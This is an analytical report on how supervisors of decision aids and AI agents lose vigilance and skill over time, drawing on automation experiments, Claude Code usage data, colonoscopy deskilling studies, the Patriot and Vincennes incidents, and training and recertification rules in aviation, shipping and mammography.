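Long use of a decision aid can make a supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. As correct outputs pile up, she may check less carefully, which raises *m*, the chance that wrong advice changes her mind. She may also forget how to do the job without the aid, which lowers *u*, her chance of being right on her own. Someone who starts the job with the aid already in place may never develop a useful *u*. Experience may also help, however. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who had already used a decision aid at work seemed to cope better when the AI withheld a score, which fits the common belief that supervisors get better at catching a system's mistakes the longer they work with it.

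### Checking over repeated use

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, give a fuller account of the experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. They had predicted that each correct diagnosis by the aid would lead students to trust it more and check it less, and that a wrong diagnosis would reduce trust and increase checking by much more.

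Trust changed as predicted, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. Contrary to the prediction, checking did not decline significantly over two hours, even among students who had only seen the aid succeed.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that practice with an aid changes which data people check. In it, 56 students ran the simulation either by hand or with one of three aids. The simplest aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the right actions, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. With practice, students who had an aid stopped looking at data that was useful but not essential, but still checked more than 90% of the data they strictly needed, which is arguably just efficient. For the most complex faults, however, confirming a diagnosis meant intervening in the system and watching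 what happened, and students with the most automated aid tended to skip that step.

When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students accepted it, although 11 of them had looked at everything they needed to refute it. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent about as long as on any other fault. This resembles how some of the 88 students looked without taking in what they saw, and it could become more common as a supervisor's checks become routine.

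Nobody in these experiments used the aid for more than a few hours, so we can only guess from them what years of use would do to checking and skill. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years at work.

### Approvals and interruptions

Records from commercial AI products cover longer periods and far more people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Unlike a decision aid, an agent acts as well as recommends. But at the time of the study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, and users who answered those requests were supervising the agent. They could also turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they saw something wrong.

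| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions with full automatic approval** | about 20% | over 40% |
| **Turns in which the user interrupts the agent** | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching for trouble, as users gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the rise in interruptions, and describes experienced users as granting agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

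These figures don't cover years of use either, because they include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The most experienced had used the product for only a few months. The rate of automatic approval passes 40% at roughly 750 sessions, which in that time means several sessions a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have trusted it more from the start, so the curve may partly reflect differences between enthusiasts and casual users.

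A bigger problem is that the logs don't record the errors that users missed. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 6 of a new user's 100 turns, and she stops it in 5 of them. An experienced user gives it harder work, so it goes wrong in 30 of her 100 turns, and she stops it in 9. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but catches 30% of the errors, while the new user catches 83%. Other invented numbers could give the experienced user the higher catch rate without changing the published interruption rates.

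A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help, because they were watching less closely, or both.

Measures of success based on transcripts can also miss undetected faults. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to judge whether users had achieved their aims in about 400,000 sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe what happened after the sessions. A session with a fault that the user, the software tests and the model all missed would therefore count as a success. The expertise rated in the study is how well users understand the task, not how long they have used the tool.

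Researchers usually have to plant errors to count how many people miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and saw a clearly dangerous command in one of their approval requests. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline was steep, but it happened within one session. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code. Those who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may already have been faster and less careful than the others. Anthropic published the result to justify making an automatic check, instead of human approval, the default on several of its plans from August 2026. The experiment is still more informative about complacency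 than the usage logs, because the researchers knew which request each tester should have refused.

### Which skills fade

A supervisor who still checks carefully may no longer know what a wrong output looks like. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this problem and mainly discusses industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. That person needs more skill than an ordinary operator because they take over when something unusual is happening. But their skills deteriorate from lack of practice, since they have been watching rather than operating.

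Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant usually learned the job by running it by hand. Their successors won't have that experience, but the plant may seem safe for years because it still relies on the first supervisors' skills, which nobody is replacing. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

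Her argument also applies to decision aids, except that the bank analyst has to recognise a fraud the program missed rather than take over the controls. As the program improves, the frauds it misses are likely to be fewer and stranger, so the analyst needs more skill to spot them but gets less practice.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument and doesn't show which skills fade or how fast. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising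 an instrument failure.

The students in Berlin showed nearly the opposite pattern. When those who had used the most automated aid went back to working by hand, they had not improved at stabilising the system, unlike the other students, but they had become better at diagnosing faults, by about as much as students who had worked by hand throughout.

One explanation fits both results. The students had kept practising diagnosis, because they had to check the aid's diagnosis before confirming it, but they had not practised stabilising the system, because the aid did that for them. The pilots had learned to handle an aircraft so thoroughly that the skill survived without much practice, but the automation navigated for them and they didn't always follow the navigation in their heads. Casner and colleagues suspected this and suggested that pilots keep their thinking skills if they stay actively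 engaged in supervising the automation.

If that is right, careful checking is also practice. An analyst who opens the account history and decides for herself whether the payment looks like fraud is practicing the skill she needs when the program is wrong. Once she stops, she loses that practice as well as the protection against the program's errors, and when she later tries to check properly she may no longer be good at it.

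### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare how doctors performed without it before and after they had become used to it.

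Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The comparison covers about three months before and three months after the aid was introduced, and leaves out the first 100 examinations each centre did after the introduction.

| Examinations without AI | Before the introduction (795) | After the introduction (648) |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one adenoma found** | 28.4% | 22.4% |
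| **Adenomas per examination** | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| **Advanced adenomas per examination** | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| **Male patients** | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| **Median age of patients** | 62 | 59 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall in adenomas per examination was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. However, few patients had advanced adenomas, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

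Changes in the patients' age and sex do not explain the fall in detection. The later group was younger, which would lower the detection rate, but it also contained more men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for both makes the fall slightly larger, with the odds of finding an adenoma dropping to 0.69 times their earlier level, compared with 0.73 before adjustment. Unrecorded differences could still matter, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

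Other changes at the centres are harder to rule out. All four introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, and the study has no comparison group of centres without it. If something else changed that winter, such as the workload, its effect would look like an effect of the AI.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, lost skill is not the most likely reason. The analysis includes 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor. It would be surprising if a few dozen examinations with AI could undo nearly three decades of practice. More plausibly, the doctors had begun to rely on the marker to draw their attention, and searched less actively on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues write of a negative effect on the doctors' behaviour. A change in behaviour might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the study did not follow the doctors for long enough to find out.

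A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in doctors' detection rates when they worked without the aid. It followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed a detection aid in half its examination rooms, and the study matched 2,356 patients examined with the aid to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without the aid, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

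These results count against the idea that using an aid inevitably erodes skill, but they come from a single centre, and the study was also observational. In both studies the doctors continued to do many examinations without AI, including about 47% of the Polish examinations after AI was introduced. Neither study therefore shows what happens to a doctor who uses an aid every day for five years, as doctors probably would in a hospital that believed in the aid.

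### Learning the job with an aid

The doctors who started below 25% had the most to learn. They found more adenomas in the rooms with the aid but did not measurably improve in the rooms without it, so the aid apparently improved their results without teaching them to find adenomas themselves. All of them were already qualified to work alone. Whether an aid teaches the skill is a more urgent question for people who have never done the job unaided.

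Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could write the full solution to both tasks if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to supervise code written by AI.

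The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent more than 30% of their available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without it learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

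They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| **Had it write all the code** | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| **Relied on it more and more** | 22 minutes | 35% |
| **Had it find and fix errors repeatedly** | 31 minutes | 24% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 22 minutes | 65% |
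| **Asked for code together with explanations** | 24 minutes | 68% |
| **Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it** | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as those without it, or better, and most of them took little longer than the rest. This is encouraging for trainers, but each row represents only about four people on average. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Requiring everyone to ask for explanations might produce weaker results.

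Random assignment makes the overall 17-point gap more trustworthy, but the gap measures something narrower than learning a job. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so they were learning a new tool in a familiar trade. They were also told to work as fast as possible, which encourages people to hand work to the aid. They took the quiz in the same session, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would close or grow after a few weeks of ordinary use.

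Shen and Tamkin cite other experiments with similar results. In research by Wu and colleagues, AI improved people's writing, but the improvement disappeared when they next wrote alone. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants doing data science, because the consultants lost the extra ability when they stopped using it.

No one knows how far this is happening in real workplaces. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that present measurements could not reliably detect AI eroding learning at scale, though it doesn't claim that this is happening. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Usage records cover millions of people, but they show how people use the skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. A hospital could start by training some of its new radiologists with the aid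 and others without it, then having both groups read the same scans unaided.

### Refresher training

These studies don't establish how often a supervisor needs refresher training, because none of them retrained similar groups at different intervals and then tested them on the aid's errors. The spacecraft simulation lasted hours, and the programmers' lesson lasted 35 minutes. The Polish doctors' detection rates fell within a few months, but probably not because they had forgotten how to find adenomas. Airlines and shipping companies retrain people at fixed intervals, but those intervals suit other skills and machines.

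An employer can choose a provisional interval and adjust it by testing people when they return, preferably both with and without the aid. For example, the invented expert with a *u* of 0.9 and an *m* of 0.3 catches 63% of the aid's errors. Five years later, she catches only 36% in a test with seeded errors. There are two simple explanations for this drop.

| | Right alone (*u*) | Changes her mind (*m*) | Catch rate |
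|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| **Five years later, if she defers more** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| **Five years later, if her skill has faded** | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

If she scores 90% on the same kinds of cases without the aid, she still has the skill, and exposing her to the aid's failures is the more promising remedy. If she scores 51%, she needs to practise the job itself. A course that only reminded her to be vigilant would then do little, because she would look harder at evidence she could no longer interpret.

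The practice should concentrate on judgement. Casner's pilots had kept their hand skills but lost track of where they were, so routine manual flying would have practised skills they still had. The bank analyst likewise needs to practise deciding from the raw account history whether a payment is fraudulent, and to be told afterwards whether she was right. The Polish doctors worked without AI about half the time and their detection rate still fell, which suggests that unaided work alone may not be enough.

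Unaided practice on real cases also deprives patients of the aid's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that applied everywhere, doctors practising without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients. Practising on recorded examinations with known results avoids this problem and allows immediate feedback. Where the work permits it, a supervisor can also answer a live case before the aid's output appears, so that she gets the practice and the patient still benefits from the aid.

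Trainees need unaided practice more than anyone, because a refresher can't restore a skill they never had. The safest course on present evidence is to have them do much of the job unaided before they start approving an aid's output, and to encourage them to use the aid for explanations as well as answers. The amount of unaided work they need probably differs from job to job, and testing them without the aid is a better way to judge it than setting a number of months.

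## How do older safety-critical trades train supervisors?

Air defence, shipping, aviation and mammography all have rules about the training a person needs before supervising a machine or reading its images. Accidents or evidence of poor work prompted many of these rules. Some require a certain number of completed hours or cases, and others require a test of skill. The difference matters for newer decision aids because they may change several times a year.

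### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar detects an object and its software classifies it, while a small crew supervises from a control van. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the crew authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. It is strictly a decision aid only in semi-automatic mode, but in both modes the crew has to notice when the software has misidentified something.

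During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and fired in what it believed was self-defence.

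*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second case. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. After the loss of the Tornado, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before launch. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. There was no ballistic missile where the software had predicted one, and the Patriot missile's seeker detected the F-18 instead.

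The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes in which they shot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot units shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 flights. The share of mistaken engagements was still high because real targets were so rare. A crew that judged the software by all the aircraft it had correctly left alone would trust it far too much when it identified a target as a missile.

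The board identified three shortfalls:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Air defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

Only the last of these is mainly about training. A supervisor's chance of being right on her own, *u*, depends on her information as well as her skill. A crew with a silent transponder and a weak link to headquarters has little to compare the software's answer with. An Army board of inquiry nevertheless decided that the evidence available at the time was enough to justify aborting the missile that hit the F-18, and recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained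 them to do.

### What the crews had practised

The Army's board criticised Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement, and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

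*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) offers one explanation for why drills suit operators better than supervisors. It uses a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen that divides work into three levels. Skill-based work, such as entering a command, takes little conscious thought. Rule-based work follows a stored instruction such as "if this happens, do that". Knowledge-based work is solving a problem without a known rule. Automation takes over most of the first level and much of the second, which leaves the supervisor with the third. Drills teach the first two levels, so a Patriot crew could become very good at work the software already did.

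The Army had good reason to know the risks of relying on the Patriot missile system's automatic mode before 2003. When it introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system designed to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies, whereas the Patriot works in crowded skies. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, however, the Army came to rely on automatic mode and reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. A 1992 paper by Hawley warned about reliance on the mode.

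Hawley is assessing his own warning, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But the board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which had no stake in his paper, reached similar conclusions about training.

### How long expertise takes

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites two estimates of how much practice a novice needs to become an expert at a complex activity. Donald Norman estimates at least 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time effort, for an entry-level expert. Ericsson and Charness estimate 10,000 hours. Neither figure comes from Patriot missile crews, and both assume practice with a coach who gives feedback rather than time on shift.

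The Army's courses are much shorter than this. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes them as they were in about 2014 to 2016. The hours below are based on a 40-hour week.

| Role | Course length | Approximate hours | Share spent on fighting an air battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enlisted operator** | 20 weeks | 800 | Some, mostly late in the course |
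| **Warrant officer (technical specialist)** | 35 weeks | 1,400 | 6 to 7 weeks on tactics |
| **Lieutenant** | 12 weeks of air defence, after 6 weeks of general training | 480 | A fraction of the course |

In the crews that Graves and colleagues observed, a lieutenant always held the post normally responsible for deciding whether to fire. These lieutenants had taken the shortest course, although they had to qualify with their units before going on duty. Warrant officers, who had usually spent years on the Patriot before their 35 weeks of training, often held other posts.

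The 5,000-hour figure is a weak basis for a rule because it describes expertise in general, and a supervisor may need only part of that expertise. Hawley also argues that crews move on to other jobs before they become proficient. If he is right, a longer course would help less than keeping people in the job longer.

### What changed after 2003

Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Trainees now encounter incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach them how to question the software's classification of an object. But as of 2017, the Army had not made training much longer and had mostly added material to old courses.

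Before a battalion went overseas, an outside team also tested its performance. The team ran three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and held a debriefing after each one. A test could last two weeks. Graves and colleagues watched two of these tests. The assessors introduced unfamiliar but plausible situations at short notice, sometimes in response to what they heard the crew say over the radio, and used later battles to work on the weaknesses they had found.

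This is close to failure exposure, with problems the crew hasn't rehearsed. Hawley and colleagues warned in 2006 that adding the faults of 2003 to the training scenarios would not be enough, because the next battle would bring different ones. The Berlin experiments support this warning, since exposure to failures had narrow effects there.

No one has published catch rates for Patriot crews from before and after these changes. The closest evidence is Hawley's observation that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. This is discouraging, but he gives no numbers, so we can't tell whether such incidents had become rarer.

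Graves and colleagues also built and tested a computer course of decision-making exercises set in an imaginary conflict in the south-eastern United States. Soldiers rated their own understanding and skills before and after the course, and reported significant improvement in 6 of 11 areas. These self-ratings are weak evidence of improvement, just as medical students' own judgments were weak evidence of how a chatbot influenced their diagnoses.

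### The opposite error on the Vincennes

In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks and engages air threats much as the Patriot does. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that Aegis worked correctly and identified the plane as civilian and climbing. The crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had intelligence of a possible attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

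This was what this report calls a false override. It shows why training can't aim only to make supervisors ready to reject an aid's output. The Vincennes crew needed to believe what was on the screen, although scepticism would have helped the Patriot crews in 2003.

Kahn and her co-authors compare how the Army and the Navy used similar technology, and describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The Navy had several sailors help identify each radar track, even when the system could do so itself, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction.

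That comparison explains why the services made different kinds of error, but it can't show which approach is safer. It is based on a handful of incidents 15 years apart and doesn't count how often either service's crews were right. The missions also differed, since a ballistic missile may leave too little time for several people to study a track. Having a person approve each launch didn't always prevent errors in the Army either. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and someone confirmed an engagement of a wrongly identified object.

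The Navy and the Army drew similar lessons from opposite errors. After more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy concluded that Aegis operators needed to practise making decisions in ambiguous situations, and that crews had to train as teams as well as individually. Hawley and colleagues recommended much the same for Patriot crews.

### Electronic charts at sea

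In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose soon after departure, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about a day and a half, while wind and current carried the ship about 17 miles off course. The receiver displayed a small sign of the change, but none of the officers noticed it. The bridge also had Loran, a separate radio navigation system, but the officers did not use it effectively to check the ship's position.

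The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, and faulted the company's training and the design of the equipment. The officers had learned to use the system largely on the job. As experienced navigators, they had the expertise to discover the error, and they had a second source of evidence available.

Ships have since moved from paper charts to electronic chart systems, which show the ship's position on a digital chart and warn of dangers ahead. International rules adopted in 2010 require officers on ships that use these systems to be trained on them. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, publishes a model course, whose 2012 edition lasts 40 hours. The course covers chart systems in general, but manufacturers arrange menus and alarms differently, so shipping companies must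 also familiarise officers with the equipment on their own ship. No international rule sets how long this must take.

Officers trained on electronic charts have still misused them. In September 2013, the tanker Ovit ran aground in the Dover Strait while following a planned route that passed directly over a sandbank. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the officers' training had not given them the knowledge to operate the system effectively. One grounding doesn't show that the training requirement has failed. To measure its effect, researchers would need accident rates for comparable officers with and without the course, but such a comparison would be hard to make now that the course is compulsory.

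### Airline pilots

Aviation ties a pilot's qualification to a particular machine more closely than the other trades do. To fly any large or jet-powered aircraft, a pilot needs a type rating, which qualifies her for one type of aircraft. She earns it by passing an oral examination and a flight test, usually in a simulator. To fly for an airline in the United States, she also needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying.

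A captain's qualification lapses unless she keeps proving her skill. Under the traditional American rules, she must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and, about halfway between checks, take either another check or approved simulator training. Many airlines use an approved alternative programme with its own schedule. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, and in 2017 it issued guidance that treats monitoring as a skill to be taught and practised.

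Regular checks don't preserve every skill. In Casner's study, airline pilots struggled to navigate without their usual automation. Commercial flying is very safe, but aircraft design, air traffic control and accident investigation also help keep it safe, so researchers can't tell from the safety record how much the checks contribute. They also have no untrained group for comparison, because the training rules apply to every pilot.

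Two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed a gap in pilot training. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. Pilots who already flew the earlier 737 could move to the Max without simulator training, and Boeing had not clearly told them about the new software. When MCAS acted on faulty data, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis.

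These pilots had type ratings and had passed their checks, but their tests covered the aircraft as it was before the software changed. When the FAA allowed the Max to fly again in 2020, it required simulator training that included the revised system.

### Reading mammograms

The American mammography rules addressed a different problem, the uneven quality of breast imaging in the 1980s. To read mammograms under the rules that took effect in 1999, a doctor needs a medical licence and either board certification or three months of training in the field. The doctor also needs 60 hours of education in mammography and must have read 240 examinations under supervision.

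A physician who reads mammograms must complete eight hours of training in a new imaging method, such as digital mammography if she trained on film, before using it on her own. To stay qualified, she must read 960 examinations every two years and complete 15 hours of continuing education every three years. If she reads too few examinations, she must read cases under supervision before working independently again.

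The requirement to keep reading is meant to protect task expertise. Buist and colleagues found in 2011 that American radiologists who read more mammograms a year raised fewer false alarms while finding a similar share of the cancers. The study did not assign workloads at random, so radiologists who were already more accurate may have read more.

Reading volume is a much weaker preparation for catching an AI's errors, because a radiologist encounters so few of them. Suppose five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, and an aid misses one cancer in ten. A radiologist who reads 960 screening examinations in two years will see about five cancers in that time, and the aid will miss one about every four years. She may not learn of the miss unless the hospital traces cancers that appear later and tells her.

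The eight-hour rule also seems to leave out AI software that only marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, because the rule applies to new ways of making those images.

### The rules compared

| | Prerequisite skill | Hours or cases | System-specific part | Test | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patriot crews (about 2014–16)** | Patriot experience for warrant officers, none for lieutenants | Courses of 12 to 35 weeks | Part or most of the course | Exams and drills, then simulated battles as a crew | Certification before overseas missions |
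| **Ships' officers (electronic charts)** | Training as a navigating officer | 40 hours in the model course | Familiarisation on board, with no fixed length | Course assessment | Officer's certificate every five years, with no separate international chart test |
| **US airline pilots** | Airline transport pilot certificate | Normally 1,500 hours of flying | Type rating | Oral exam and flight test | Check or simulator training about every six months for captains |
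| **US mammogram readers** | Medical licence, with certification or three months' training | 60 hours and 240 supervised readings | Eight hours for a new imaging method | Usually a specialty exam, but no regular test of accuracy | 960 readings every two years |

Rules that require a set number of training hours are popular because an inspector can check compliance from a certificate, but trainees can meet them without learning much. Hawley and colleagues object that people learn at different speeds, so a fixed-length course will release some trainees before they are ready. They want trainees to finish when they reach a standard.

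A test is not enough by itself, though. Patriot crews had to qualify before 2003, but Hawley says the Army judged them mainly on carrying out set procedures. He and his colleagues point out that a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about the air battle as a whole. A fraud analyst could likewise pass a test on opening account histories and filling in reason codes without being able to recognise fraud. The Army's later simulated battles are a better model because assessors judged the whole job and included problems the crews had not seen before.

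### Aids that keep changing

Training on a particular system loses value when the system changes. If the bank's supplier retrains its fraud program in June, an analyst who completed eight hours on the old version in January still has a valid certificate, but she may be watching for errors the program no longer makes. Practice at the underlying task stays useful for longer. A radiologist's 960 readings help her recognise cancer whichever version of the software she uses, provided she works out her own answer and doesn't just confirm the aid's.

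The airline practice of tying qualification to a specific system seems the most useful for decision aids, but aircraft types change slowly and type ratings are expensive. A hospital could not send every radiologist back for a full course after each update. It could instead retest a sample of them on new cases and give everyone a short session on what had changed. The Patriot's simulated battles suggest that such a test should include unannounced errors, since a new version's first failures may not resemble the old one's.

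Private cars have no such rule. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles because its controls might not prevent drivers from misusing an automated steering feature. It sent an over-the-air software update that added warnings and checks. According to Kahn and colleagues, drivers could read a text summary but did not have to complete any training or pass a test. Four months later, the American road safety regulator began investigating whether the update had worked.

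Retesting after an update also requires somebody to know about the update. The 737 Max pilots could not have asked for training on software they had not heard of, and a hospital is in the same position if a supplier changes its model without saying so.

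## How much training is enough, and how can it be tested?

An employer who retests supervisors whenever an aid changes has to decide what counts as a pass, while a rule based on training hours avoids that decision. "Enough" training could mean either enough for the supervisor to know when to trust the aid or enough for the organisation to trust the supervisor.

### Trusting the aid and trusting the supervisor

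A supervisor has reason to trust the aid on a case if it is more likely to be right than she is. Suppose the bank's program is right on 95% of payments, the analyst alone would be right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 of every 100 payments, and the program will be right on about 19 of those. When they disagree, she should accept the program's answer unless something about the payment gives her reason to think it is wrong.

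A person who supervises a decision aid can't learn its accuracy just by working with it. To be 95% confident that an aid errs in no more than 2% of cases, someone has to compare 149 of its outputs with known answers and find no errors. The supplier or the employer should do this test.

The organisation has reason to trust the supervisor if its decisions are better with her than without her. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, similarly describe effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system. If a program is better at detecting fraud than the analyst who supervises it, she has good reason to trust it. But if she always accepts its decisions, her approval stops no fraud, and the bank is mistaken to count it as a safeguard.

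### Why there is no standard number of hours

To find out how many hours a supervisor needs, researchers would have to give similar people different amounts of the same training and count the errors each group caught. None of the studies described so far did this. Singh, Tiwari and Singh came closest, but their extra half-hour was simply more time with the automation. Neither the trials in Pakistan nor the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues varied the amount of training.

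Longer training would not necessarily help. None of the students Bahner and colleagues studied had practised with false diagnoses, so another eight hours of the same training might not have taught them to catch one.

Even a well-designed study would produce a recommended number of hours for only one task, one aid and one kind of trainee, and that number would be based on an average. If trainees catch 80% of errors on average after 20 hours, some may catch 95% and others 60%, yet all would receive the same certificate for completing the hours. A performance test can tell them apart. It can also show that someone with relevant experience, such as a former fraud investigator, doesn't need the course. Hours are still useful for planning a course.

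### When a supervisor adds accuracy

A test needs a pass mark, and the lowest defensible one is the point at which the supervisor stops doing more harm than good. Let *p* be the aid's accuracy, *r* the supervisor's catch rate and *f* her false override rate. The aid is wrong in a share 1 − *p* of cases, and she corrects *r* of those. It is right in a share *p*, and she spoils *f* of those. The accuracy of the final decisions is therefore

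*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *f*

and she improves on the aid only if

(1 − *p*) × *r* > *p* × *f*

The table shows the false override rate at which her benefit disappears.

| Aid's accuracy (*p*) | Limit on *f* if she catches 60% of errors | Limit on *f* if she catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 15% | 22.5% |
| **95%** | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| **99%** | 0.6% | 0.9% |

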